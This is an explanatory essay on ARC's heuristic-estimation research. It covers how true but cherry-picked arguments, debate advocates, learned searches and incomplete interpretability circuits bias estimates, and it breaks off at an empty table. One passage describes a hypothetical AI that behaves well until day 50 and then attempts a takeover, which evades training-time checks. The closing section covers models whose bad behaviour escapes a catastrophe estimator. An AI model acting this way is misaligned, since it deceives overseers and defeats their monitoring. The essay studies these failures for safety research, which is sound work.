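Sometimes there is good reason to think the discarded terms are small. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies wide networks with random weights. The paper's program tracks cumulants, which extend means and covariances to larger groups of variables, up to a chosen order. In a layer of n neurons, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, and later terms in the formula contain its square, its cube and so on. With 256 neurons, the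 covariance, its square and its cube are around 1/16, 1/256 and 1/4,096, so cutting the formula short adds little error.

The same shortcut fails when a neuron is paired with itself, because that covariance does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. Their theoretical result is about the average error over random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents it as an early step. ARC expects trained networks to have a lot of structure, so a default that is safe for random weights might leave out something important after training.

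### Estimating the chance of a solution to Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Fermat proved the case n = 4, and Andrew Wiles published a proof of the full theorem in 1995. Because the answer is known, the theorem is a useful test of heuristic estimates. Christiano and colleagues work through the estimates someone might make without knowing the proof.

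For n = 4, let a be at least as large as b. There are a choices of b, and a⁴ + b⁴ lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. About 0.19a of the a⁴ whole numbers in that range are fourth powers. If numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ are no more or less likely than others to be fourth powers, the chance of a solution for a given a is about a × 0.19a/a⁴, or 0.19/a². The range contains no fourth powers when a is below 6. Combining the chances for all larger a gives a 2.8% probability that a solution exists. Further considerations change this figure.

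| Consideration added | Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | Removes about 0.5 points | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another | Multiplies by 0.61 | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are commoner near a⁴ than near 2a⁴ | Raises by 18% | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | Raises by a third | 2.2% |

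The first correction is a direct check. The only fourth power between 6⁴ and 2 × 6⁴ is 7⁴ = 2,401. Subtracting 6⁴ = 1,296 leaves 1,105, which is between 5⁴ and 6⁴ and so is not a fourth power. The second correction removes double counting. If a and b share a factor, dividing by it gives a smaller solution, so the smallest solution has no shared factor, which is true of only about 61% of pairs. The last two corrections raise the estimate because they show that numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ and fourth powers tend to occur in the same places.

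Since there is no solution, the first two corrections moved the estimate towards the truth and the last two moved it away. A search that stopped after two corrections would have reported 1.4%, and one that stopped after four would have reported 2.2%, which is further from the truth despite using more information. A search that found only the last two would have reported about 4.4%. None of these is an unreasonable degree of belief for someone who had only those arguments, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone which arguments went into it.

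Divisors other than 5 produce similar corrections, but Christiano and colleagues say these do not consistently raise or lower the estimate. Checking more small values of a does help, because most of the estimated probability of a solution comes from small numbers. After a modest number of checks, they put the probability that there is no solution at 99.99%.

The estimate for cubes needs a much larger revision. When n = 3, the chance of a solution for a given a shrinks only in proportion to 1/a, so the expected number of solutions grows without limit as larger values of a are included. The method therefore gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but a computer search finds none. If the estimate were right, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive.

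The missing argument begins with an identity that holds for all numbers A and B:

(A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³)³ + (−A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³)³ = 27AB(A + B)(A² + AB + B²)³.

Any solution of Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³ can be used to produce a larger one, so solutions of different sizes are related, whereas the estimate had treated them as independent. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

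Such a drop is unusual. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The basic heuristic argument again predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly, and this time it was right. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Before anyone found the identity for cubes or a counterexample to Euler's conjecture, the two estimates would have looked equally good.

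### True arguments that make an estimate worse

It would be convenient if every valid argument brought G closer to the truth, or at least no further from it. Christiano and colleagues call this property monotonic improvement. For any quantity Y, any existing arguments π₁, ..., πₙ and any new argument π, it requires

|G(Y | π, π₁, ..., πₙ) − Y| ≤ |G(Y | π₁, ..., πₙ) − Y|.

They left it off their list of desirable properties because they do not expect even an ideal estimator to have it.

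Their example is a sum A + B + C, where each number is either 1 or −1 and G has no information favouring either value. The default estimate is 0. An argument then proves that A = 1, which raises the estimate to 1. There are still four possible combinations of values for B and C.

| B | C | True sum | Error of the estimate 0 | Error of the estimate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
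| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The argument improves the estimate in three cases and worsens it in the fourth, where B and C are both −1. If the four cases are equally likely, the mean squared error falls from 3 to 2, so learning A helps on average. Learning B as well would reduce the error to 1, and learning all three would reduce it to 0.

The sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120 shows the same effect. The initial estimate is 90, and Christiano and colleagues give the true sum as 78. Computing the first digit, a 5, raises the estimate to 90.5, which is further from the truth. The second digit, a 4, brings it back to 90, and the estimate reaches 78 once all twenty digits are known.

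The average improvement in the three-sign example depends on the default being right on average. When a default is wrong for a whole class of problems, extra arguments can make estimates systematically worse. The 2022 paper gives an example with a network of n points, where each link between two points has a weight. The weight of a round trip is the product of the weights of its links, and the task is to add up the weights of all the round trips that visit every point once.

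A crude estimate uses only the average weight of a link. One argument improves on it by using the fact that a round trip leaves each point exactly once, and another uses the fact that it arrives at each point exactly once. An estimator can combine the two arguments by modeling n random draws of links, with heavier links more likely, and treating the two conditions as independent. For many kinds of network, this works better than either argument alone. But Christiano and colleagues found that the combination can be much worse than the crude estimate when the weights follow a power law, with a few links far heavier than the rest.

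A very heavy link often comes up twice in the same draw. A repeated link breaks both conditions, so the two conditions are strongly related. Without a correction for repeats, a search that had found two good arguments could give a worse estimate than a search that had found neither. With the correction, Christiano and colleagues typically got a better estimate than either argument gives alone.

### Chance, omission and selection

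The errors in these examples come from chance, the variation that remains when nothing relevant is left to explain, and from omission, the failure to find a relation that would have changed the estimate. ARC illustrates the difference with a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on about 49% of inputs, although a naive argument gives an estimate of 50%.

The estimate might be missing 1% because it omits the fact that some gates reuse the same inputs. An argument that accounts for the shared inputs would then correct it without running the circuit. Alternatively, the output might depend on only 10 of the input bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An argument can show that only those 10 bits matter, but it cannot explain the 49%, which is due to chance. G can find that figure only by running the circuit on the combinations one by one, and it counts any it has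 no time to run as 50/50.

An estimator's probabilities account for chance, such as the 5% probability of finding no solutions for cubes, but not for arguments the estimator missed. A missed argument can matter a great deal when the quantity being estimated is tiny. The 2022 paper gives the example of 15 balls on a frictionless pool table, all starting on the left half and moving in random directions. If we treat the balls as independent, the probability that most of them are on the left after t seconds approaches 50% exponentially fast.

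But if every ball moves almost parallel to the line dividing the two halves, and they start far enough apart not to collide, they will all stay on the left. The probability of this shrinks only in proportion to 1/t¹⁵, which is eventually much slower than exponential decay. The estimate of 50% is still very close, but for large t, nearly all of the remaining difference from 50% comes from this possibility, which the presumption of independence leaves out. An estimate of that difference based on the presumption would therefore be far too small.

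Selection is another source of error. It arises when an argument's content affects whether G receives it. This can happen because someone wants a particular answer or because of how the search works. In the three-sign example, suppose the search passes on a proof of a sign only when the sign is 1. Every argument G receives is true, but G counts each missing sign as 0 when it is really −1. Once the search has passed on every 1, the estimate is too high by the number of missing signs, which averages 1.5.

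If the search had left out signs at random, the errors would have averaged zero. The default estimate of 0, made with no arguments, also has an average error of zero. With the selective search, each proof G receives increases the overestimate on average, so searching longer makes the bias worse.

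## How a choice of true arguments can drive an estimate from the truth

When a search reported only the positive signs in a sum of three, the estimate was too high by 1.5 on average. With thousands of signs, the same kind of search can push the estimate far beyond any plausible value of the sum. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues work through increasingly severe cases in which every argument is a correct calculation and the error comes only from the choice of arguments.

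### Ten thousand signs

Suppose Y is the sum of 10,000 values, each either 1 or −1, and G starts with no information about the sign of any value or any relation among the values. Its default estimate of Y is therefore 0. Each argument calculates one value exactly, and G then updates its estimate of that value only, so its estimate of Y is always the sum of the values calculated so far.

If the signs behave like fair coin flips, the sum has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so it usually lies between −200 and 200. The table compares some ways of choosing what to show, with the typical (root-mean-square) error in the last column.

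| Values shown | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 100 at random | Usually within 20 of 0 | 99.5 |
| The first 100 positive values | +100 | 141 |
| All the positive values | About +5,000 | About 5,000 |

A hundred random values move the estimate by about 10 and barely improve it, because 9,900 values remain unknown. A hundred positive values make the estimate noticeably worse than it would be with no arguments. A search can easily collect them by calculating about 200 values and keeping only the positive half. Showing every positive value moves the estimate by 50 standard deviations, to a total that fair coin flips would practically never produce.

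The search has shown G about 5,000 values of 1, and G correctly adds them up to about 5,000. Its error comes from counting each value in the other half as 0 when it is −1. Each further argument lowers the estimate by only 1, so the estimate reaches the truth only when the search has shown all 10,000 values.

The estimators that interest Christiano and colleagues are deductive. A calculated value changes their estimate of a sum only because it is one of the sum's terms, as with the network that output 1 on all 100 inputs that G tried. G therefore infers nothing more from thousands of positive values in a row, even if such a run looks suspicious. An inductive method such as random sampling also generalises from the values it has sampled.

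Generalising from the selected values would make the estimate much worse. After 100 positive values, an inductive estimate that treated them as a random sample would be close to +10,000, compared with G's +100. Christiano and colleagues point out that an inductive inference depends on whether the examples are representative, while a deductive change depends only on the value being part of the sum. G can therefore use a calculation without information about why the search chose it, but for the same reason it can't correct for the selection. It would need some information about the selection rule to treat the missing values as probably negative.

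The error grows with the number of terms. According to Christiano and colleagues, if a sum of n terms has a standard deviation of ε, selected arguments can push the estimate off by about ε√n. For 10,000 signs, ε and √n are both 100, so ε√n is 10,000. Showing all the positive values produces an error half that size, because only half the values are positive.

| Number of signs | Standard deviation of the sum | Estimate after all the positive values | Positive values needed to move the estimate by one standard deviation |
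|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 10 (10% of all values) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 100 (1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) |

For a longer sum, a selective search has to reveal more values to distort the estimate noticeably, but they are a smaller fraction of all the values in the sum.

Selection biases the estimate this much only when the terms are of similar size. Suppose instead that the terms have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, each with a random sign. The sum has a standard deviation of about 1.15, and showing only the positive terms raises the estimate by about 1 on average, however many terms there are. A few large terms make up nearly all of the sum, so choosing among the rest has little effect.

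### A sum that never becomes safe

One might still hope that enough good arguments would settle an estimate so firmly that selected ones could no longer move it. Christiano and colleagues show that this fails for some infinite sums. Take

Y = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + ...,

where each f(x) is 1 or −1 at random and s is a constant between 1/2 and 1. The variance of Y is the sum of 1/x²ˢ over all x, which is finite because 2s is greater than 1. It follows that the series converges to a finite value with probability 1. But the sum of 1/xˢ is infinite because s is less than 1, so the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. The series converges only because the two cancel.

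When s is 2/3, the variance is about 3.6 and the standard deviation about 1.9, so Y is usually between −4 and 4. A search that shows only the positive terms gives very different answers.

| Terms examined | Estimate from the positive terms alone |
|---|---|
| First thousand | About 14 |
| First million | About 149 |
| First billion | About 1,500 |

A selective search can drive the estimate far from the truth even when it follows an unbiased one. G's estimate from the first million terms is typically within about 0.2 of the truth. Adding only the positive terms between the millionth and the billionth then raises the estimate by about 1,350, and adding only the negative terms lowers it by as much. However many terms G has already included, a selection of the remaining terms can still move the estimate arbitrarily far in either direction.

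A search can steer an estimate even if it eventually presents every term of a conditionally convergent series, because it can choose their order. Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that rearranging the terms of such a series can produce any total. A good estimator ignores the order of a given set of arguments, but the order in which a search finds them determines which set the estimator G has at any moment.

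The estimate can drift without limit only if the N-th term is divided by N raised to a power of 1 or less. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, described a similar sum in which a hash function supplies the signs. He first divided the N-th term by N² and then suggested that N¹·⁵ might be needed to cause trouble. Both exponents are too large. With N², the sizes of all the terms add up to only about 1.64, so no selection can move the estimate further than that.

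### Two opposed advocates

An obvious remedy is to run two searches, one for arguments that raise the estimate and one for arguments that lower it. This resembles debate, an AI safety proposal for judging answers that people find hard to check, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano and two other researchers proposed debate in 2018. He and his colleagues consider a version for G in which two advocates take turns adding an argument and G makes its estimate from all of them.

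Suppose a sum has 3,000 terms, of which 1,000 are +2 and 2,000 are −1, so the true total is 0. G is given these proportions but not which term has which value. Its default estimate for each term is therefore 0, and its initial estimate of the total is correct. Each argument again calculates a single term. On every turn, the high advocate shows a +2 and the low advocate shows a −1.

| Turns taken | From the high advocate | From the low advocate | Estimate |
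|---|---|---|---|
| 100 each | +200 | −100 | +100 |
| 500 each | +1,000 | −500 | +500 |
| 1,000 each | +2,000 | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| 1,000 more for the low advocate alone | +2,000 | −2,000 | 0 |

After 1,000 turns each, G has received two-thirds of the terms and its estimate is off by 1,000. An estimate from 2,000 random terms would usually be within about 75 of the truth. The two sides have equally strong cases overall, but the high advocate has fewer, larger arguments, so each pair of turns raises the estimate by 1. The estimate recovers only if the low advocate can continue after the high advocate has run out of arguments.

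Giving the low advocate two turns for each of its opponent's would solve the problem in this example. But the right ratio depends on how common and how large the arguments on each side are, so it will differ for other quantities.

With infinitely many terms, the high advocate never runs out. Christiano and colleagues return to the earlier series, but now each f(x) has a 1/3 chance of being +2 and a 2/3 chance of being −1. The average is still 0, and the series still converges with probability 1. The k-th value of +2 occurs at about x = 3k and the k-th value of −1 at about x = 1.5k. On turn k, the high advocate therefore adds about 2/(3k)ˢ and the low advocate subtracts about 1/(1.5k)ˢ. After m turns each, the estimate is approximately

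(2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ × (1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... + 1/mˢ).

Because s is less than 1, 2ˢ is less than 2 and the first factor is positive. The second factor grows without limit, so the estimate does too. With s = 2/3, the estimate is about 5 after 1,000 turns each, 59 after a million and 595 after a billion. The standard deviation of the true sum is about 2.7.

Equal search time would work better than equal turns in the finite example. If each advocate examines 300 terms and shows everything that helps its case, the high advocate finds about 100 values of +2 and the low advocate about 200 values of −1, which cancel. But this assumes both advocates need the same time to find an argument of a given weight. Xu argued that for some quantities, arguments on one side are far easier to find. He imagined a hash function that gives 1 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest, so the low advocate finds arguments three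 times as fast. Filan objected that the estimate should be below zero in that case. The objection is fair, since part of the low advocate's advantage reflects the truth, but Xu's general point does not depend on this example. One advocate might, for example, have a shortcut that reveals many useful terms at once while the other has to check terms one by one.

Researchers had studied similar weaknesses in debate before the 2022 paper. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses a simple model to examine how well debates track the truth, including the special case of a judge who can take in only a limited amount of information. A similar limit causes the error in the 3,000-term example, because the advocates would together show every term if they had enough turns. Later debate designs have more elaborate rules, but the guarantee of one 2025 design depends on independent evidence,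 according to the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*.

### Swinging between proven bounds

The infinite sums so far have no proven upper or lower limit. If someone could prove that Y lies between −1 and 1, respect for proofs would keep G's estimate in that range, which would limit how far selected arguments could move it. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity with proven bounds for which the estimate still never settles.

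The construction starts with the series for s = 2/3 and random signs, and clips its running total so that anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below −1 counts as −1. Y is the limit of the clipped total. If the clipped total has no limit, Y is the highest value it keeps coming close to, so Y is defined for any signs. The clipping makes it trivial to prove that Y always lies between −1 and 1.

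Suppose that a search shows G enough negative terms to add up to −100. For Y to be above −1, the remaining terms would have to raise the total by more than 99. Their standard deviation is at most 1.9, so G assigns this a probability of less than 0.1%, and its estimate of Y is very close to −1. The search can then show positive terms until the total reaches +100, which moves the estimate close to 1, and then return to negative terms. Neither kind of term runs out, because each kind adds up to infinity.

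| Stage | New terms shown | Total of all terms shown | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 154,000 negative | −100 | Close to −1 |
| 2 | About 1.2 million positive | +100 | Close to 1 |
| 3 | About 3.9 million negative | −100 | Close to −1 |

Each swing takes more arguments than the last, but another swing is always possible. The first could take far fewer arguments than the table shows. Christiano and colleagues chose 100 to make the proof simple, but a sum of −10, which takes about 210 negative terms, already brings the estimate close to −1.

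The proven bound limits the error to 2, which is no restriction on a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1. G also assigns high confidence to its estimate at every stage, because it treats the unseen terms as random and correctly calculates that random terms would almost never cancel such a large total. Christiano and colleagues add that in a variant with unequal values, like the +2 and −1 above, a debate between two advocates would swing back and forth for ever.

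### How common are poorly behaved quantities?

These constructions threaten a goal that Christiano and colleagues set out earlier in their paper. They want G to accept sound informal arguments, such as the one for the number of twin primes, without also accepting spurious ones. Nobody has defined a spurious argument, so they propose a test for cases where a large revision would be very surprising. If an informal argument supports an estimate μ, there should be a formal version π such that

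G(Y | π₁, ..., πₙ) ≈ μ for every set of arguments that includes π.

The other arguments in the set may be as misleading as anyone can make them. In the example with 10,000 signs, no short π could pass this test, because a search can always add thousands of positive values that π did not cover.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the problem currently seems to be confined to "poorly behaved" quantities, and they still regard G's output as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. But they concede that if a subtler form of cherry-picking stopped estimates of arbitrary quantities from converging, their goal would be impossible and the project of formalising heuristic arguments would be in question. They suspect that estimates would be guaranteed to converge under a condition like absolute convergence, which requires a series to converge when every term is replaced by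 its absolute value. They do not know how to define this condition for G and find it disappointing that a proven bound is not enough.

The twin prime estimate fits their view well. Its corrections start with a doubling for parity, soon become tiny, and together multiply the original figure by about 1.32. The worst a search could do is supply only the parity correction, which would make the estimate 1.5 times too high, or every correction except parity, which would make it half what it should be. Once G has the corrections for 2, 3, 5 and 7, no choice among those for larger primes can change the estimate by more than about 3.5%. The corrections shrink so quickly that selection matters little after the first few, as in the sum with terms of 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

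Arguments that calculate individual cases can make an estimate worse even when they are all true. The usual refinement of the twin prime estimate predicts about 8,250 pairs below a million, and the true number is 8,169. A search could list all 8,169 pairs and leave out the numbers that don't begin a pair. If G follows the rule for sums, it counts each listed pair as 1 and leaves the other numbers at their default probabilities, which still add up to nearly 8,000. The estimate then rises from about 8,250 to roughly 16,000, almost double the true number.

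The same trick fails for the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, the example Christiano and colleagues use when they set out their goal. Listing a trillion pairs would change that estimate by less than one part in 10⁶⁰. Similarly, they think it is easy to find arguments that change the probability that some SHA-256 input produces all zeros by about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but that finding one that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis. In both cases, selected calculations can't change the estimate much because no feasible search can reach enough of the terms, not because the terms have some special mathematical property.

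Even finite, ordinary quantities can therefore be poorly behaved. Christiano and colleagues call the finite version "a serious quantitative failure". A search can bias an estimate when the estimate's uncertainty is spread over many small, unrelated contributions and the search can reveal enough of them individually. How often this happens in practice depends on both the quantity and what a single argument can reveal.

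Neural networks could plausibly meet these conditions. Sparse covariance propagation, for instance, counts every unlisted covariance as 0. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs. Suppose that each pair contributes either +1/16 or -1/16 to some later quantity, and that the signs are unrelated. The contributions would typically add up to about +11 or -11, but a list of only the positive ones would give an estimate of about 1,020. Real contributions differ in size and may be related, so this is an illustration, not a prediction. Unlike with SHA-256, though, the size of the problem would not protect the estimate, because a computer can examine all 32,640 pairs.

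In 2023, Xu described the problem more broadly than the paper had. He told Filan that for any quantity with enough noise, some heuristic argument will include only the positive noise and another only the negative, even if there is every reason to expect the noise to average to zero. He called this "naively quite a big problem" for the whole approach if it ever relies on an unrestricted search for arguments. He hoped to avoid it by giving G everything the search had examined, including what it discarded.

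In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues still list cherry-picked arguments among the main unsolved problems. They ask what G should return if an argument calculates all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. G could return the total of the positive terms, but researchers would then need a separate measure of quality to mark the argument as poor. Alternatively, G itself could be required to detect the selection. They do not choose between these options. They say that penalising arguments for each calculation they contain would help a search find better ones but would not stop cherry-picked arguments from biasing G's estimate.

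## How a learned search introduces bias without trying to mislead

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues define cherry-picked arguments as ones optimised to make G's estimate as small or as large as possible. They designed their selective searches to find such arguments, but a trained search can find them by accident. Training is a form of optimisation, and it can favour arguments that move the estimate one way even if nobody wants a particular answer.

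### Rewards that depend on the estimate

A search model needs a training reward, and the obvious rewards depend on G's output. Suppose a developer wants arguments about how often networks fail, and a typical network fails on 1 input in 10,000. The developer runs each network on 1,000 random inputs and rewards the search more the closer G's estimate is to the failure rate in that sample. About 90% of these samples contain no failures, so an estimate of 0 usually gets the highest reward. The search learns to supply true arguments that lower the estimate and to leave out those that raise it.

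Squaring the gap would remove this bias on average, because the few samples with a failure would count for much more. But if failures are so rare that no training sample contains one, an estimate of 0 scores best under either rule.

The same problem has been reported with a different kind of estimate. In Kim and Sandholm's poker experiment, a value function tuned to reduce variance made every player appear to be winning. We can only infer that a search for heuristic arguments would behave similarly, because nobody yet has a general estimator to train such a search against.

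### Arguments that are easier to find on one side

The 2022 paper showed that a debate can go wrong when one advocate has more efficient arguments. A single search that doesn't argue for either side could have the same problem. Suppose Y is the sum of 50 effects of +1 and 50 effects of −1, and G counts each effect as 0 until an argument covers it. An argument for a positive effect takes 50 lines and an argument for a negative one takes 200, so covering all 100 effects would take 12,500 lines. If the search is limited to 2,500 lines and picks the arguments that change the estimate most per line, it will cover all 50 positive effects and none of the negative ones. G then returns 50, although the true sum is 0.

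In his interview with Xu, Filan gave the example of a ball rolling down a ramp. The simplest way to estimate its speed at the bottom is to assume that all the energy from its fall goes into forward motion, which gives 4.4 metres per second for a drop of one metre. A solid ball that rolls without slipping puts two-sevenths of that energy into spinning, which lowers the speed to 3.7 metres per second, and air resistance lowers it further. Filan pointed out that corrections like these can only reduce the estimate. Xu agreed that someone who knows a system's structure can sometimes predict which way further arguments will move the estimate. A search that tends to stop before reaching such corrections will therefore tend to overestimate the speed.

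### Stopping when the answer looks plausible

A search can stop early without causing bias. Suppose it works through 10,000 random signs in a fixed order and reports every one it sees. Wherever it stops, the unseen signs still have an expected average of zero. This holds even if the search uses the running total to decide when to stop, because that total doesn't help predict the remaining signs.

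G's default estimates are not always calibrated, however, and Christiano and colleagues do not require them to be. Imagine 1,000 networks that each fail on 1% of inputs. Because of missing arguments, G's first estimate is 2% for half of them and 0.5% for the rest. The developer expects a rate of about 0.5%, so an estimate of 2% looks wrong and the search continues until it finds the missing argument. An estimate of 0.5% looks fine, so the search stops. The high estimates fall to 1% and the low ones do not change, so the average estimate is 0.75%, a quarter below the true rate.

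Every argument in this example is true, and it is sensible to examine a surprising result more closely. A trained search could learn to do the same if it were rewarded for quickly reaching answers that reviewers accept. This is also an inference, not a finding about a working estimator.

### Training on typical cases

Suppose a network does something harmful only when 20 intermediate values all equal 1, and each of them equals 1 half the time. With no known relation between the values, G estimates the probability of harm as 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Christiano and colleagues note that an argument showing that two of the values are almost always equal should double the estimate. If a shared trigger makes all 20 equal, the true probability is one half.

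A search trained on networks where such values are unrelated would have learned not to spend time looking for relationships between them. Its estimates would be excellent on those networks but wrong by a factor of 500,000 on this one. Omissions are known to distort estimates, but the claim that training on typical cases would cause them is an inference.

Sometimes the training cases cannot reveal the structure at all. Filan described an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. If training covers only the first 40 days, as Xu supposed, the check gives the same result every time. A search rewarded only for accurate estimates on those days gets no extra reward for examining what happens when the result changes. Xu hoped that a proper explanation of the good behaviour would have to include the fact that the result never changed during training,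 so that a monitor could raise an alarm when it did.

### Why more searching may not help

A longer search can find more relations, but only of the kinds it can detect. Let a and b be independent random bits and let c = XOR(a, b), which is 1 when a and b differ. Any two of these bits are independent, so a search for related pairs correctly finds none. G therefore estimates a probability of 1/8 that all three bits are 1. The true probability is 0, because c is 0 whenever a and b are both 1. Checking the pairs again would not change the estimate, because the relation involves all three bits.

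Repeated runs can make such a gap harder to notice. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of finding any given relation between two values but never finds a relation that needs three. Ten runs find about 97% of the two-value relations, and an eleventh adds less than one percentage point. The estimate seems to have converged because it has almost stopped changing, but every three-value relation is still missing. Agreement between runs is good evidence only if they miss different relations, and runs of one trained model with different random seeds mostly miss the same ones.

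Several methods can share the same blind spots. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. It compared attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. At one layer, six measures of attention patterns all failed to flag a head that mattered when the researchers disabled it.

From early on, ARC has worried about how hard it is to find arguments. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called the search for sufficiently specific explanations a natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan, because there was no simple reason to expect the problem to be tractable.

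### Parts of a network that work against a behaviour

Researchers who study trained networks have run into a form of cherry-picking. They often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of the network's parts that produces it. To test a circuit, they run the network with the output of every other part replaced by a reference value, such as that part's average output. A circuit is much like a heuristic argument, because it lists the parts that matter and uses the reference value as the default for the rest.

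Some parts, known as negative components, work against the behaviour, and leaving out only those parts overstates it. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, part B subtracts 2 and part C adds 2, for a total of 3. A circuit of A and C gives 5 because it omits B. A circuit of A alone gives exactly 3 because B and C cancel out, so a search for the smallest accurate circuit would choose it. But if C stops working on some new input, the true score drops to 1 while the circuit still gives 3.

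In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found that some attention heads copy the right name, Mary, to the end of the sentence, while others, the negative components, make that name less likely. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) repeated the method and found both kinds. It also found backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally copy the name.

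The effect can be large. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn made-up labels from examples in a prompt. A prompt might label pleasant experiences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then ask for the label of a new sentence. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. Each extra nat multiplies the odds of the right label over the wrong one by about 2.7.

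In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found 24 "brake" heads that push against the most recent label. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages raised the model's margin for the right answer by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while doing the same to 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats. An explanation that left out the brake heads would therefore greatly overstate this margin. It would also miss that the brake heads counteract other heads that favour recent examples. Without the brake heads, the model leans towards whichever label came last.

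No single head in the tested layers changed the margin by more than 0.14 nats, so a search that tested one head at a time and kept only those with an effect above 0.2 nats would have found none of the brakes.

### Are circuit explanations complete?

Wang and colleagues asked that a circuit be complete as well as accurate. Roughly, if researchers disable any subset of its parts, the circuit should still behave like the full network with the same parts disabled. A circuit that omits a backup part, or a part that counteracts others, can fail this test even if it matches the full network when nothing is disabled.

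Gao and Gao tested their explanation by keeping only the heads they had identified and the late layers' other processing units at the position where the model gives its answer. They left the rest of the computation unchanged. The intact model's margin was 0.55 nats with symbols as labels and 1.14 with rare words. The table shows how the margin changed when they replaced the other heads' outputs with outputs from similar prompts.

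| Heads kept | Change with symbol labels | Change with rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| 79 identified heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| 189 identified heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| A random set | About −0.65 | −0.98 |

The larger circuit produces more than twice the margin it is supposed to explain. It includes many brakes, but the late heads it omits also reduce the margin on balance. Gao and Gao consider the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, and it does contain enough to produce the behaviour, but its margin is far too high as an estimate of the behaviour's strength.

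The result also depends on the reference value, which can matter as much as the choice of heads. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, a smaller identified set of heads did no better than a random set or none at all. In an early version of the test, they mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, which moved the results by up to a nat in either direction.

Redundant parts cause a different kind of omission. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares them to an OR gate. If either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, disabling one changes nothing, so a search that disables one part at a time discards both. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that a redundant part may affect the behaviour only after the main circuit has been disabled. Testing parts in combination would reveal the redundant ones, but there are too many combinations to test. Qwen3-4B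 has 1,152 attention heads, which form about 663,000 pairs and 254 million groups of three.

Adding up separate effects can also overstate the combined effect. In *Gotta Catch them all*, disabling the six most important heads together had 17% to 24% of the sum of their individual effects. The top ten heads accounted for 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of the full layers, so most of the behaviour lay outside any short list of heads.

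A search cannot rely on a fixed list length either. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied how models close brackets in code and counted the heads a circuit needed to recover at least 90% of a model's performance, counting a head separately at each position. For GPT-2 Large, the circuit needed 18 for one closing bracket, 4,902 for two and 6,748 for three. A search that had learned from the easiest task to stop after 20 would have missed nearly all the heads needed for the other two.

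Negative components also appear in larger models. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling a few heads with extreme importance scores produced as many as 271 more correct predictions in a model with 15 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that circuits were competing and that removing some heads resolved this. Even if they are wrong, the gain shows that some heads had been reducing the model's accuracy.

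*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides evidence against such bias. It tested 75 circuits across five small models. Disabling the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six, so no backup took over. The search had found parts the models needed for this task. The test is weaker evidence that the search finds negative components, because accuracy would also fall to zero if the circuit contained every part that helps and none that hinders.

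### Training a system to lower its estimate

So far, the search has examined a fixed network. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed using heuristic estimates of rare failures to check finished models, and perhaps to reduce the risk during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the goal as training a model against its estimated rate of catastrophe.

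The estimate can fall because the bad behaviour becomes rarer, or because the behaviour comes to depend on structure that the search misses. In the made-up example below, training maximises the reward for useful work minus 2 points for each percentage point of estimated bad behaviour.

| Network | Reward for work | True rate | Estimated rate | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
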